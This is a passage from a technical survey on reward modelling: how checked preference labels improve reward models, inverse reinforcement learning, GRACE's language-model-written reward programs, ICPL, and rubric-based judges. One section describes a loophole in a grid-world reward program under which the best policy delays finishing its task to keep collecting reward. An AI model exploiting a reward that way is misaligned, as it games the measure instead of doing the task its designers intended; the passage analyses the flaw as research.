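Liu and colleagues separated the effect of dataset size from the effect of checking the data. They trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from the same collection, with different levels of checking. The collection was an early version of their dataset, with 16 million preference pairs. The scores are averages across benchmarks.

| Training data | At the start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
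|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Checked by language models and a reward model only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Checked with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Checked with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

One round of checked data improved the model more than eight rounds of unchecked data. Training on a further 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. When the labels were checked, more data did help, and the largest gains came when the team added the most. With only 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

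How people checked the labels also mattered. Annotators' work raised the average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they had the language model's guide, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools.

The earlier calculation helps explain this. On pairs with an objective answer, annotators without language-model tools matched the carefully checked label 81% of the time. Language models guided by people and by similar checked examples matched it 93% of the time. If the checked labels are right and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a label is worth 0.30 bits at 81% accuracy and 0.63 bits at 93%, so one of the more accurate labels carries about as much information as two of the others. The 93% may be somewhat too high, because the examples in the prompts came from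 the same checked collection.

These results apply best to questions with clear answers. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Many of the benchmarks also test clear-cut cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict procedure may miss the preferences of minorities.

### Ways to manage with fewer labels

Pretraining a reward model on cheap preferences can avoid the need to collect many expensive ones. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three public datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from the one trained on forum votes. The table shows style-corrected accuracy on some of their tests.

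| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after forum votes | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between chatbots | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Python programs | 70.5% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 60.5% |

Reward models trained first on the forum votes and then on 7,000 preference pairs did better on 16 of 18 tests than models trained on 100,000 pairs without the votes. When neither model used the votes, the smaller dataset gave better results on only five tests. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so these results don't show exactly how many comparisons the votes replaced. Most of the benefit disappeared when preference data was plentiful. With 800,000 pairs, training on the votes first raised accuracy on the Python test by only 0.1 percentage points.

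Developers can also choose which pairs to label. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data, then asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. In theory, these pairs are more informative than ones the models can already predict, but choosing them made the results worse on some tasks. Models can disagree because a pair is hard to judge, and a label on such a pair teaches them little. Liu and colleagues had more success searching for pairs similar to the reward model's known mistakes. Combined with human-labelled examples in the prompts, this search raised the benchmark score achieved with language-model labels by 0.9 points, without any extra human labels for the new pairs.

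AI labels are cheaper than human ones, but they improve a dataset less if language models have already labelled it. In a single round, human checking raised Liu and colleagues' average score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models without human examples raised it by 0.1.

People can also give feedback as written comments, which contain more information than a choice between two answers because they can name a missing fact or a clumsy sentence. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used 100 written comments on summaries to produce improved versions, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unimproved summaries. However, this method trains the policy directly and produces no reward model that could score new answers.

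### Where more data stopped helping

Training on all available preference data is not a good strategy. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the popular public datasets combined, it averaged 68.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an 800,000-pair dataset gave the best results on mathematics and code but the worst on harmlessness, at 60.5%.

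A dataset's value also depends on how closely it matches the intended use. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of public datasets, training on 100,000 votes from a chatbot comparison site gave the highest accuracy, 69.4%, on a test built from votes on the same site. Training on the same data gave an average score of only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, well below many other datasets.

A reward model trained on the forum data can keep improving on one measure after it has stopped improving on another. Wang and colleagues had versions of their 72-billion-parameter model pick the best of 256 answers from a smaller language model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge picks the better answer, results peaked after 600,000 pairs. On three direct tests of subjective preferences, the reward model levelled off at around 3 million pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise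 answers, results kept improving until 10 million.

Style explains part of this difference. As training went on, the reward model chose shorter answers, which AlpacaEval's judge tends to score lower. But the scores on subjective tests did not improve with more data even after Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting. They suspect that forum users and the people or AI models behind those tests also judge answers by different standards beyond style. If so, more votes from the same forum would not raise those scores.

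## How is a reward recovered as a program, and from how many demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, so it needs no comparisons. The result is usually a neural network, which is as hard to read as any other reward model. In a newer approach, a language model writes the reward as a short program. On a set of simple grid tasks, this approach needed only eight demonstrations per task.

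### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical aim of inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, as

$$\max_R\;\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,R)-J(\pi,R).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J$ is a policy's average total reward. For each candidate reward $R$, the inner step finds the policy that earns the most. The outer step then chooses the reward that makes the gap between that policy's earnings and the expert's smallest. The gap is zero when no policy could earn more than the expert.

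Many rewards can meet this condition, consistent with Skalse and colleagues' results on demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere meets it, because all policies then score the same. Practical methods therefore need another criterion for choosing among these rewards.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, avoids the choice by copying the expert's behaviour directly. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as a game between a policy and a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. Suppose an action in some state is three times as common in the expert's data as in the policy's. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, its best estimate for that action is 0.75. The policy gets a higher reward for behaviour with a higher estimate, so it gradually becomes more like the expert. Once the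 policy and the expert behave identically, the best estimate is 0.5 for everything, so the discriminator no longer provides a useful reward for training a new policy.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from 2018, solves this by building a reward $r$ into the discriminator:

$$D=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

$\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) explains that the policy trains on $\log D-\log(1-D)$. With this $D$, that simplifies to $r-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. When the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5, $r$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An action the expert takes 80% of the time then has a reward of −0.22, and one the expert takes 20% of the time has a reward of −1.61. The reward still separates good actions from bad ones after training, and carries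 over better than GAIL's to environments where the same actions have different effects.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a version of AIRL to train language models from expert solutions to reasoning problems. It tried three settings, which differed in how often the policy received a reward. In 7 of 9 cases, the policy trained with the best setting for that case beat a model that had only imitated the solutions. Sometimes the learned reward rose while accuracy on new questions did not, much as in overoptimisation. In all these methods, the reward is still a neural network.

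### Programs written from instructions

Zhou and Li's *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2022) was an earlier attempt to get a readable reward from demonstrations. A programmer writes a reward program with gaps, and a few demonstrations determine how to fill them. For a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F, the programmer might write "one point whenever the temperature is within __ degrees of __", and a log of the room's temperature would supply the 2 and the 70. The programmer still has to know what kind of rule to write.

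Language models can write the whole program. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes a reward function, the system trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function using a summary of the training statistics. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka uses the true reward to select the best of its candidate programs.

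Code as Reward, from 2024, uses a model that processes images and text to write a reward program from a visual description of the task. It needs that description or an example of the goal, along with a hand-written pipeline. Code as Reward and Eureka both design a reward for a goal that has already been stated, so a developer who has only recordings of good behaviour, and no statement of what makes it good, could not use either.

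ELEMENTAL, a 2025 method, comes closer to recovering the reward. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a language model that can process images writes functions that measure features of the task, and inverse reinforcement learning then builds the reward from these functions.

Code can also be hard to understand. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) describes Eureka's rewards as effective but hard to interpret and not built from reusable parts.

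### How GRACE searches for a program

GRACE ("Generating Rewards As CodE") recovers a reward program from demonstrations without a task description or the true reward. Sapora and colleagues developed it at Apple, released it in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The method starts with two sets of trajectories, one from an expert and one from a policy that acts at random. A language model reads some of the expert trajectories and writes several Python functions that each take a state and return a number. It is instructed to write functions that give high rewards to expert states and low rewards to all others. In the experiments, the researchers did not give it the environment's source code or a description of how the environment works.

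GRACE then gives each program a *fitness* score, using AIRL's discriminator:

$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\log(1-D)],\qquad D=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+\pi}.$$

The first term averages over expert states and the second over the other, *negative* states. Suppose a program gives a reward of 2 to one expert state and −2 to one negative state, and the policy chooses evenly among four actions, so $\pi=0.25$. For the expert state, $D=7.39/7.64=0.967$, and its logarithm is −0.03. For the negative state, $D=0.135/0.385=0.351$, and the logarithm of $1-D$ is −0.43. The fitness is therefore about −0.47.

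Both terms are averages of log probabilities, so the fitness cannot be above 0. When Sapora and colleagues report "a fitness of 1.0", they mean an accuracy of 1.0, which is when a program gives every expert state a higher reward than the negative states. The program in the example would also have an accuracy of 1.0.

Fitness also depends on the size of the rewards. A program that gives 100 to the expert state and 0 to the negative state still ranks them correctly, but its fitness is −1.61. Adding 5 to both original rewards lowers the fitness from −0.47 to −4.40, whereas adding a constant does not change the Bradley–Terry loss.

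GRACE uses *evolutionary search* because a program, unlike a neural network, can't be improved by small adjustments to weights. It keeps a population of 20 programs and repeatedly selects some to revise, with probability proportional to $e^{f}$, where $f$ is a program's fitness. A program with a fitness of −0.47 is therefore about three times as likely to be selected as one with a fitness of −1.61. The language model receives the selected program's code, a sample of the states the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The fittest programs survive to the next round, or *generation*, and the search runs for up to 100 generations.

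In one example, an early program for a grid world used the number 3 for yellow. By the tenth generation, the language model had changed yellow to 4, assigned 3 to purple and added boxes to the list of objects that an instruction might mention.

The search can also collect new data. GRACE trains a policy for a limited time on the best program and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples. This can reveal behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task. But the policy's successful trajectories also count as negative examples. Sapora and colleagues used this step only for simulated robots.

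Sometimes a program identifies success correctly but gives the policy too little guidance on how to reach it. The researchers then show the language model complete expert trajectories with the reward at each step, and ask it to revise the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. In a task of opening two doors, policies trained on the first program got stuck, while those trained on the revised programs learned the task quickly.

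### Reading a reward program

GRACE produced a program for tasks in which an agent moves around a grid and has to reach an object, such as a red ball. This is a shortened version, without the helper functions:

```python
def reward(state, target):
    agent = find_agent(state)
    matches = find_objects(state, target)
    if agent is None or len(matches) == 0:
        return 0.0
    if cell_in_front(agent) in matches:
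        return 100.0
    distance = min(steps_between(agent, m) for m in matches)
    return 1.0 / (1.0 + distance)
```

The first two lines of the function find the agent and every object that fits the instruction. If either is missing, the reward is 0. If the agent is directly facing a matching object, the task is done and the reward is 100. Otherwise, the program counts the steps to the nearest match, ignoring obstacles, and gives a small reward for being close. An agent three steps away gets 0.25, and one beside the object but facing the wrong way gets 0.5. An earlier version gave the full 100 to any agent within one step of the object, whichever way it was facing.

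The code also contains a loophole. A run ends as soon as the agent succeeds, but an agent that stands beside the ball and looks away earns 0.5 at every step. The researchers' training settings reduce the value of later rewards by only 0.1% per step, so an agent that waits 50 steps before turning to face the ball gains about 24 points and loses about 5 to the delay. Under this program, the best policy is to delay success for as long as possible. Sapora and colleagues measured how often policies succeeded, which would not reveal a delay. Potential shaping would close the loophole, because it rewards the agent for getting closer instead of for being close.

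A person can find this flaw with a pencil, without running any experiments.

The reward program for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper is much less informative. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbers labeled features 0 to 10. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a reader needs to know the simulator to tell what feature 5 measures or why it earns a bonus. The program's comments are also unreliable. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, but the code subtracts 2 points when the value is −1, and a later line subtracts another half point.

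### Eight demonstrations in a grid world

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE most thoroughly in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. They used 20 tasks, three of which they designed themselves. A bot that solves the tasks perfectly supplied the demonstrations. The researchers trained each program on up to eight demonstrations and eight random trajectories, then tested it on several hundred others.

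With eight random trajectories, average accuracy rose from 59% with one demonstration to 70% with two, 81% with four and 100% with eight. The number of random trajectories mattered less, since eight demonstrations and one random trajectory still gave 95%.

The eight demonstrations provided only eight positive examples, because only the last state of each one counted as positive. The method also had the advantage that these states were known to show the completed task, since BabyAI ends a run when the agent succeeds. Recordings of ordinary human work rarely stop exactly when the task is done.

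The researchers then trained policies on the programs, each for 10 million steps of play, and compared them with policies trained on the true reward or by GAIL. The table shows how often policies succeeded on some of the tasks.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
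| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick up an object in a given location | 21% | 0% | 26% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Move two balls to the correct rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-task test, one reward for all tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 tasks. It did better than the true reward on seven tasks, equally well on nine and worse on four. A recovered reward can do better than the true one because BabyAI's true reward comes only when the agent succeeds, while a program can also reward progress towards the goal.

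GRACE used far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, but its programs also received the grid as exact codes for each object's type and colour. GAIL's discriminator, a small vision-language model, had to work these out from pictures. With only eight demonstrations, GAIL almost never succeeded on most tasks, so it needed more data to learn from pictures. The experiment does not show how many demonstrations GAIL would have needed with the same codes as GRACE.

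BabyAI is public, so the language model may have seen its code or descriptions of its tasks during training. The three new tasks were meant to rule this out. GRACE's programs reached full accuracy on them too, but the policy results are less reassuring. On two of the three, even training on the true reward almost never produced a successful policy. On the third, where the agent must find a key and open the door of the same colour, the policy trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the one trained on the true reward.

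A reward program can rank every test state correctly and still train a poor policy, partly because the policy may reach states that neither the expert nor a random agent visited. As with neural reward models, accuracy on held-out data is an imperfect guide to how good the trained policy will be.

### Simulated robots and a phone

The second set of tests used four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their states are lists of measurements instead of named objects, so the language model in GRACE wrote code to compare the average and spread of each measurement between expert and negative states. The table shows each policy's average total reward, measured with the true reward, and the standard deviation across five runs.

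| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 | 1902 ± 183 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 | 3871 ± 408 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 |
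| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 | 4772 ± 251 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 |

On Hopper and Walker, GRACE was about as good as the neural methods with 200 demonstrations, given how much the runs varied. On Ant, it clearly beat AIRL and was slightly ahead of GAIL. On Humanoid, which has the largest state, GAIL and AIRL did better than GRACE and matched the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasoned poorly about such long lists of numbers. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, worked about as well as GPT-4o, so the method does not depend on one company's model.

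Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE matches or beats the other methods on all tasks with less training data, but on Humanoid it did worse than at least one of them. Readers can't check the claim about training data for the robots, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of MuJoCo demonstrations that GRACE used. The results show that a program can work as a reward for a simulated robot, but not that finding the program took fewer demonstrations.

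Even if GRACE needs few demonstrations, it uses a lot of computation. Finding a reward for each robot took about 2,000 calls to a language model, which is what writing 20 new programs in each of 100 generations would require. For the robots, GRACE also collected new trajectories ten times from a policy in training.

The third test used recordings of people operating Android phones. It covered three tasks in the Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one. About 800 recordings from other apps served as negative examples. The reward programs read a text description of the screen, while the language model that wrote them could also see an image of it.

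The timer program is a sensible reward that anyone can check. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the correct digits in order, and 100 when the time on the screen matches the instruction. For six hours, or 6:00:00, the correct digits are 60000. After the user types the 6, the reward is $0.2+0.7\times\tfrac15=0.34$.

The evidence that it works is weaker than in the grid world. GRACE's programs perfectly separated demonstrations from negative examples in the test set, but that set was only 20% of the recordings, or about two demonstrations per task. Most of the negative examples came from other apps, so a program could reject them just by checking whether the Clock app was open. When the researchers trained policies on a simulated phone, average success stayed between roughly 68% and 72% with both GRACE's rewards and the true reward. The policy apparently had most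 of this success before training, which left little room for either reward to help.

### Where reward programs fail

GRACE works best when the important parts of a state already have names or simple codes. Sapora and colleagues give the example of an instruction to go to the cat. A program can measure the distance to an object labelled "cat", but code that recognises a cat in an image is extremely hard to write. Code can also fail completely if a small change in the environment breaks one of its assumptions, while a neural network's performance often declines more gradually. The researchers don't know whether GRACE could make good use of thousands or millions of demonstrations, as neural methods can.

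They suggest letting reward programs call existing neural networks, such as object detectors, or including a small network for the part that is hard to code. A person could then read the overall rule but not how the network identifies a cat, for example. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* raises a related problem with coded rewards in general, which is that a program can be precise about the available measurements and still reward the wrong behaviour if those measurements leave out something important.

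*Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns a readable reward for real robots from camera images and a small number of demonstrations. The system first converts the images into a description of movement. A language model then proposes the structure of a program that measures progress, and a separate search sets the program's numerical values. The reward uses potential shaping, which avoids loopholes like the one in the grid-world program.

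Memery and Subr's method could help with long lists of numbers by turning a record of coordinates into a list of named events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. It evolves small programs that detect these events in a physics simulation. The event lists were easier for language models to reason about than the coordinates. Memery and Subr also use the events to write reward programs from goals stated in words, so they design rewards rather than recover them from behaviour. The event detectors must be relearned for each environment.

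In both projects, demonstrations can still fit more than one reward. In the two-door task, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the doors had to open. In the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Those programs fitted the demonstrations, because an expert who opens the doors in the right order also opens both doors. According to Sapora and colleagues, adding a trajectory that shows the mistake, such as opening the doors in the wrong order, easily corrects the reward. Someone who reads the program and knows the task can see which trajectory to add.

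## Do readable rewards need less data than preference-trained reward models?

In the GRACE paper, Sapora and colleagues write that methods based on human or AI feedback train a reward model that isn't interpretable, and that these methods often need more examples. Neural reward models are indeed hard to interpret. They support the claim about examples only by citing InstructGPT, Motif and a 2024 comparison of ways to get rewards from language models. Their experiments compare GRACE with GAIL and AIRL, which learn neural rewards from demonstrations, but not with a reward model trained on preferences. We therefore can't infer from GAIL's 2,000 demonstrations how many comparisons such a reward model would have needed on the same grid-world tasks.

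### Correcting the counts

The published counts seem to favour readable rewards heavily, but the methods had different tasks and used different things besides labels.

| Method and task | Form of the reward | Labels or demonstrations | What else it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, one grid-world task | Python code | 8 demonstrations | 8 random trajectories, a language model that writes code |
| Christiano and colleagues, one simulated robot task | Neural network | 700 human comparisons | No pretrained model |
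| ONI, NetHack | Neural network | No human labels | About 810,000 game messages labelled by a language model |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Neural network | 64,832 human comparisons | A pretrained language model |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, chatbot answers | Neural network | 26 million pairs, of which people checked under 2% | A pretrained language model, and other models to check labels |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A grid-world goal fits in about ten lines of Python, but nobody has written down a rule for what makes an essay good. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks are closer to GRACE's robot tests, and their reward model needed only 700 comparisons. Sapora and colleagues don't report how many robot demonstrations GRACE used, so it's impossible to tell which method needed less data even on these similar tasks.

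GRACE also starts with a language model that has already learned about doors, keys and robots, so the eight demonstrations only have to pick out one rule from many plausible ones. Sapora and colleagues suggest that this prior knowledge explains the method's efficiency. The data behind a GRACE reward therefore includes the language model's pretraining text. Motif and ONI use the same kind of knowledge, but their language models supply it as labels instead of code. Neither method needs human labels or demonstrations, so both need less of that data than GRACE.

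A 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, cited in the GRACE paper, came closer to a direct test. On simulated robot-arm tasks, GPT-4o wrote reward code for policies that saw only camera images. The policies succeeded 79% of the time when GPT-4o's prompt included expert demonstrations and 0% when it didn't. When the code could read the robot's own measurements, success was 76% with background knowledge about the environment and 5% without it. A neural reward model trained on preferences from PaliGemma, a smaller open model, reached 72% from images alone. The three best results are about equal given the margins of error, so in this experiment the readable reward needed extra examples or expert knowledge to match the preference-trained model.

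Counting only labels and demonstrations also leaves out other data and computation. GRACE used negative trajectories and, for each robot, about 2,000 language-model calls and ten rounds of new data from a policy in training. Zheng and colleagues got ONI's 810,000 labels from an 8-billion-parameter model that ran for 19 to 20 hours while the policy trained. A developer with plenty of computing power but few experts would weigh these requirements very differently from one with many experts but little computing power.

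### Demonstrations and comparisons as information

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide more because it contains a choice at every step. If an expert picks one of four equally plausible actions at each of 20 steps, the trajectory can provide up to $20\times\log_2 4=40$ bits. But most of those bits concern how to reach the goal. Identifying the goal among ten objects in a grid takes only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, and later steps mostly repeat the evidence from earlier ones.

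Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, convert demonstrations into comparisons so that one neural reward model can learn from both. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration $d$ as better than every trajectory $\tau_k$ that the agent itself has produced. In its simplest form, the probability that training tries to raise is

$$P=\frac{e^{R(d)}}{e^{R(d)}+\sum_k e^{R(\tau_k)}}.$$

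With one agent trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With 100 trajectories, one demonstration provides 100 orderings. If all the agent's trajectories score 0, the demonstration needs a score of 4.6 for a 99% probability against one of them, and 9.2 for the same probability against 100.

Those 100 orderings provide much less information than 100 separate comparisons. Brown and colleagues note that demonstrations usually look very different from the agent's behaviour, so the reward model easily learns to tell them apart. Once it gives a demonstration a 99% chance of beating some trajectory, learning that the demonstration won provides less than 0.02 bits of information. A comparison between two of the agent's own attempts is usually harder to predict, so its label can provide more information.

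Brown and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on preferences, on demonstrations and on a mixture with half as much of each. They generated all the feedback from the true reward. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the average final reward was 3,000 with demonstrations and 1,510 with preferences. For another robot, Half Cheetah, the scores were almost equal, at 5,020 and 4,960, and the mixture reached 5,650. However, the researchers had chosen the amount of each kind of feedback so that it would work moderately well on its own, so the scores don't show how many comparisons one demonstration is worth.

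Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations can, so having more bits doesn't guarantee a better-determined reward. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, so they can't be used for movements like the simulated robot's backflip.

### Reward programs chosen by preference

The GRACE results mix the effects of using code and using demonstrations. Learning a readable reward from preferences separates the two, and Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this with reward programs in *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning). The language model learns from preferences in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

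GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes six reward functions. The researchers train a policy on each one, and a judge watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions for those two policies, along with a record of how the parts of the reward changed during training, and writes six more. After five rounds, the judge picks the best of the five winners. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so each round takes nine. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of $5\times9+4=49$ comparisons.

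Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that train a neural reward model on comparisons between trajectories. Most of the tests used the true task score instead of a human judge. The table shows the best of those three methods on five tasks. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs from task to task.

| Task | Neural, 49 comparisons | Neural, 15,000 comparisons | 30 programs, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
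|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Franka Cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons. But the programs that GPT-4 wrote without any feedback also beat the neural methods trained on 15,000 comparisons, on these tasks and the other two difficult ones. Most of the advantage therefore came from GPT-4's knowledge, the task description and the source code, none of which the neural reward models had. The 49 comparisons did improve the programs, most clearly on Ant and Shadow Hand, although results varied a lot between runs.

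The "no feedback" column also relies on some feedback, because it reports the highest true score among the programs. A developer without the true score would need 29 comparisons to find the best of 30.

Seven volunteers then replaced the simulated judge on five of the existing tasks. Their choices led to scores similar to or slightly below those from simulated preferences. On three of the five tasks, Yu and colleagues consider the results better than those from the programs written without feedback.

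One volunteer also taught a simulated humanoid to jump like a person, a task with no obvious formula. With most programs, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose an attempt at a two-legged jump, even though the robot never left the ground. By the last rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from programs written without feedback.

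This is the best evidence that a few dozen human comparisons can shape a reward program beyond what the language model would have written without them. But the comparisons were slow to collect because people had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors could judge one short clip after another.

### Principles and rubrics learned from comparisons

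For written answers, researchers have learned criteria in ordinary language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with comparisons and searches for principles that explain them, the reverse of Anthropic's procedure. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and has a language model apply each remaining principle to the training pairs. The final list contains the principles whose correct verdicts most outnumber their incorrect ones. An LLM judge then applies this list to new pairs.

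In one test, the researchers made up 30 pairs that followed three arbitrary preferences, including cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The language model had no reason to expect these preferences. With only ten pairs for each, the method still found principles that were often close to the real ones and that clearly improved the judge's agreement with the labels.

The researchers also reversed the labels in a set of human judgements, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of new reversed labels when given principles learned from 65 reversed pairs, and with 27% without the principles. In a larger test, with 324 training pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles made little difference on the original labels, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences.

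Principles learned from 65 pairs clearly changed the judge's behaviour, but they did not capture the simpler rule of reversing all of GPT-4o's usual verdicts, which would have given 73% agreement in the first test and 66% in the second. Findeis and colleagues report that a fine-tuned reward model did worse than the principles when data were scarce, but they expect that one trained on far more data might do better.

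Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, make the boldest claim about data. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain the preference and checks whether a judge using them picks the right answer. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria. The method then selects a varied set of criteria by maximising a quantity called the *coding rate*,

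$$C=\tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^{\top}E\Big),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of criteria, each column of $E$ is the embedding of one criterion and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and $\varepsilon^2=0.1$. A single criterion gives a coding rate of 1.20. Adding a copy of it leaves the rate at 1.20, while adding one with a perpendicular embedding raises it to 1.79, so the method avoids repetition.

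After 70 preference pairs, the search settled on about 60 criteria under five headings. Using these criteria, the open language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on *RewardBench 2*. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built from the same model was trained on 26 million pairs and scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as using roughly 370,000 times less data.

That ratio overstates how much the 70 pairs contributed. The rubrics improved Qwen3-8B's score by 6.54%, so it scored about 75% as a judge without any pairs. Seventy labels can provide at most 70 bits about people's preferences, enough to specify about nine characters of text. Almost everything in the rubrics must therefore come from what the language model had already learned about good answers. Skywork's developers used 26 million pairs, but their model may have needed far fewer to reach that score. In their tests, an early version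 trained on 290,000 checked pairs had already beaten the best earlier open model. Still, a short written rubric can match a strong neural reward model on this benchmark if a capable judge applies it.

Several papers from 2026 extend the idea, usually by training more of the system. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns rubrics for judging generated images. A language model proposes the rubrics, and logistic regression fits a weight to each one, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rubrics to zero. The result is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of rubric scores. Under Zhu and colleagues' error bound, a reward with ten rubrics should need far fewer comparisons than one with thousands of features. But the reward can be accurate only if the language model proposes the right rubrics.

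*C2* (2026) generated helpful and misleading rubrics for 5,000 preference pairs and trained a judge on the pairs and rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, the judge averaged 78.5% across benchmarks, matching a judge that was trained without rubrics and then given some from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, and rewards them for predicting people's preferences. People can read the rubrics in both systems, but some of what each system learned from the labels is in its judge's weights.

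### Objections to readable rewards

Zheng and colleagues, who built ONI, argue that code can express only rewards that reduce to compact, explicit logic. Code also needs a state that a program can read, and they see no easy way for it to handle images or free text. GRACE's weaker result on the Humanoid robot is consistent with these limits. Programs that call neural networks could cover more tasks, and rubrics can already express criteria such as politeness, but both make the reward depend on an opaque model again.

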